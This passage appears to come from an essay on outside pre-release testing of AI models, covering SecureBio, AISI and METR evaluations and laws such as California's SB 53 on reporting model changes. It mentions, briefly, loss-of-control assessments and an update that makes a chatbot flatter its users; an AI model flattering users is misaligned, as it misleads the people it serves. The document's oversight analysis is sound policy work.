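SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. It tested them from 2 to 9 April 2026, about two weeks before the release, with the biological content filters switched off. Part of the testing was open-ended conversation, which is close to what an expert comparison requires. But OpenAI mostly described the two checkpoints together in its published summary and didn't report how their behaviour in those conversations differed. Both checkpoints also differed slightly from the released model, on which SecureBio planned to repeat its tests.

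AISI made a more direct comparison in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), testing both models and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. This shows that outsiders can get access to three successive models at once. AISI published the report on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2's release, but it measured what the models could break into, not how their manner had changed.

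METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version of the model, and access to its raw reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

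Outsiders cannot examine every release either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of only three models from mid-November 2025 to late September 2026: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Its reports may also appear inside a developer's own card, as happened with Claude Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

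A developer could make outside comparisons more useful without giving outsiders much more time. It could run a large set of prompts through the old and new versions in advance, with identical settings, and hand over both sets of answers on the first day. The outside experts would still need live access to follow up their suspicions. They would also need to know that the developer hadn't chosen flattering prompts, which they could ensure by supplying the prompts themselves.

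### What the law requires when a model changes

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require a report. The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law.

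The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example because further training has changed what the model can do.

None of these rules specifically requires a developer to have experts compare the old and new versions. They also focus on severe risks such as large-scale attacks and loss of control, so an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users might not trigger them. For such changes, users depend mainly on voluntary commitments such as OpenAI's promise to let qualitative warnings block a launch.
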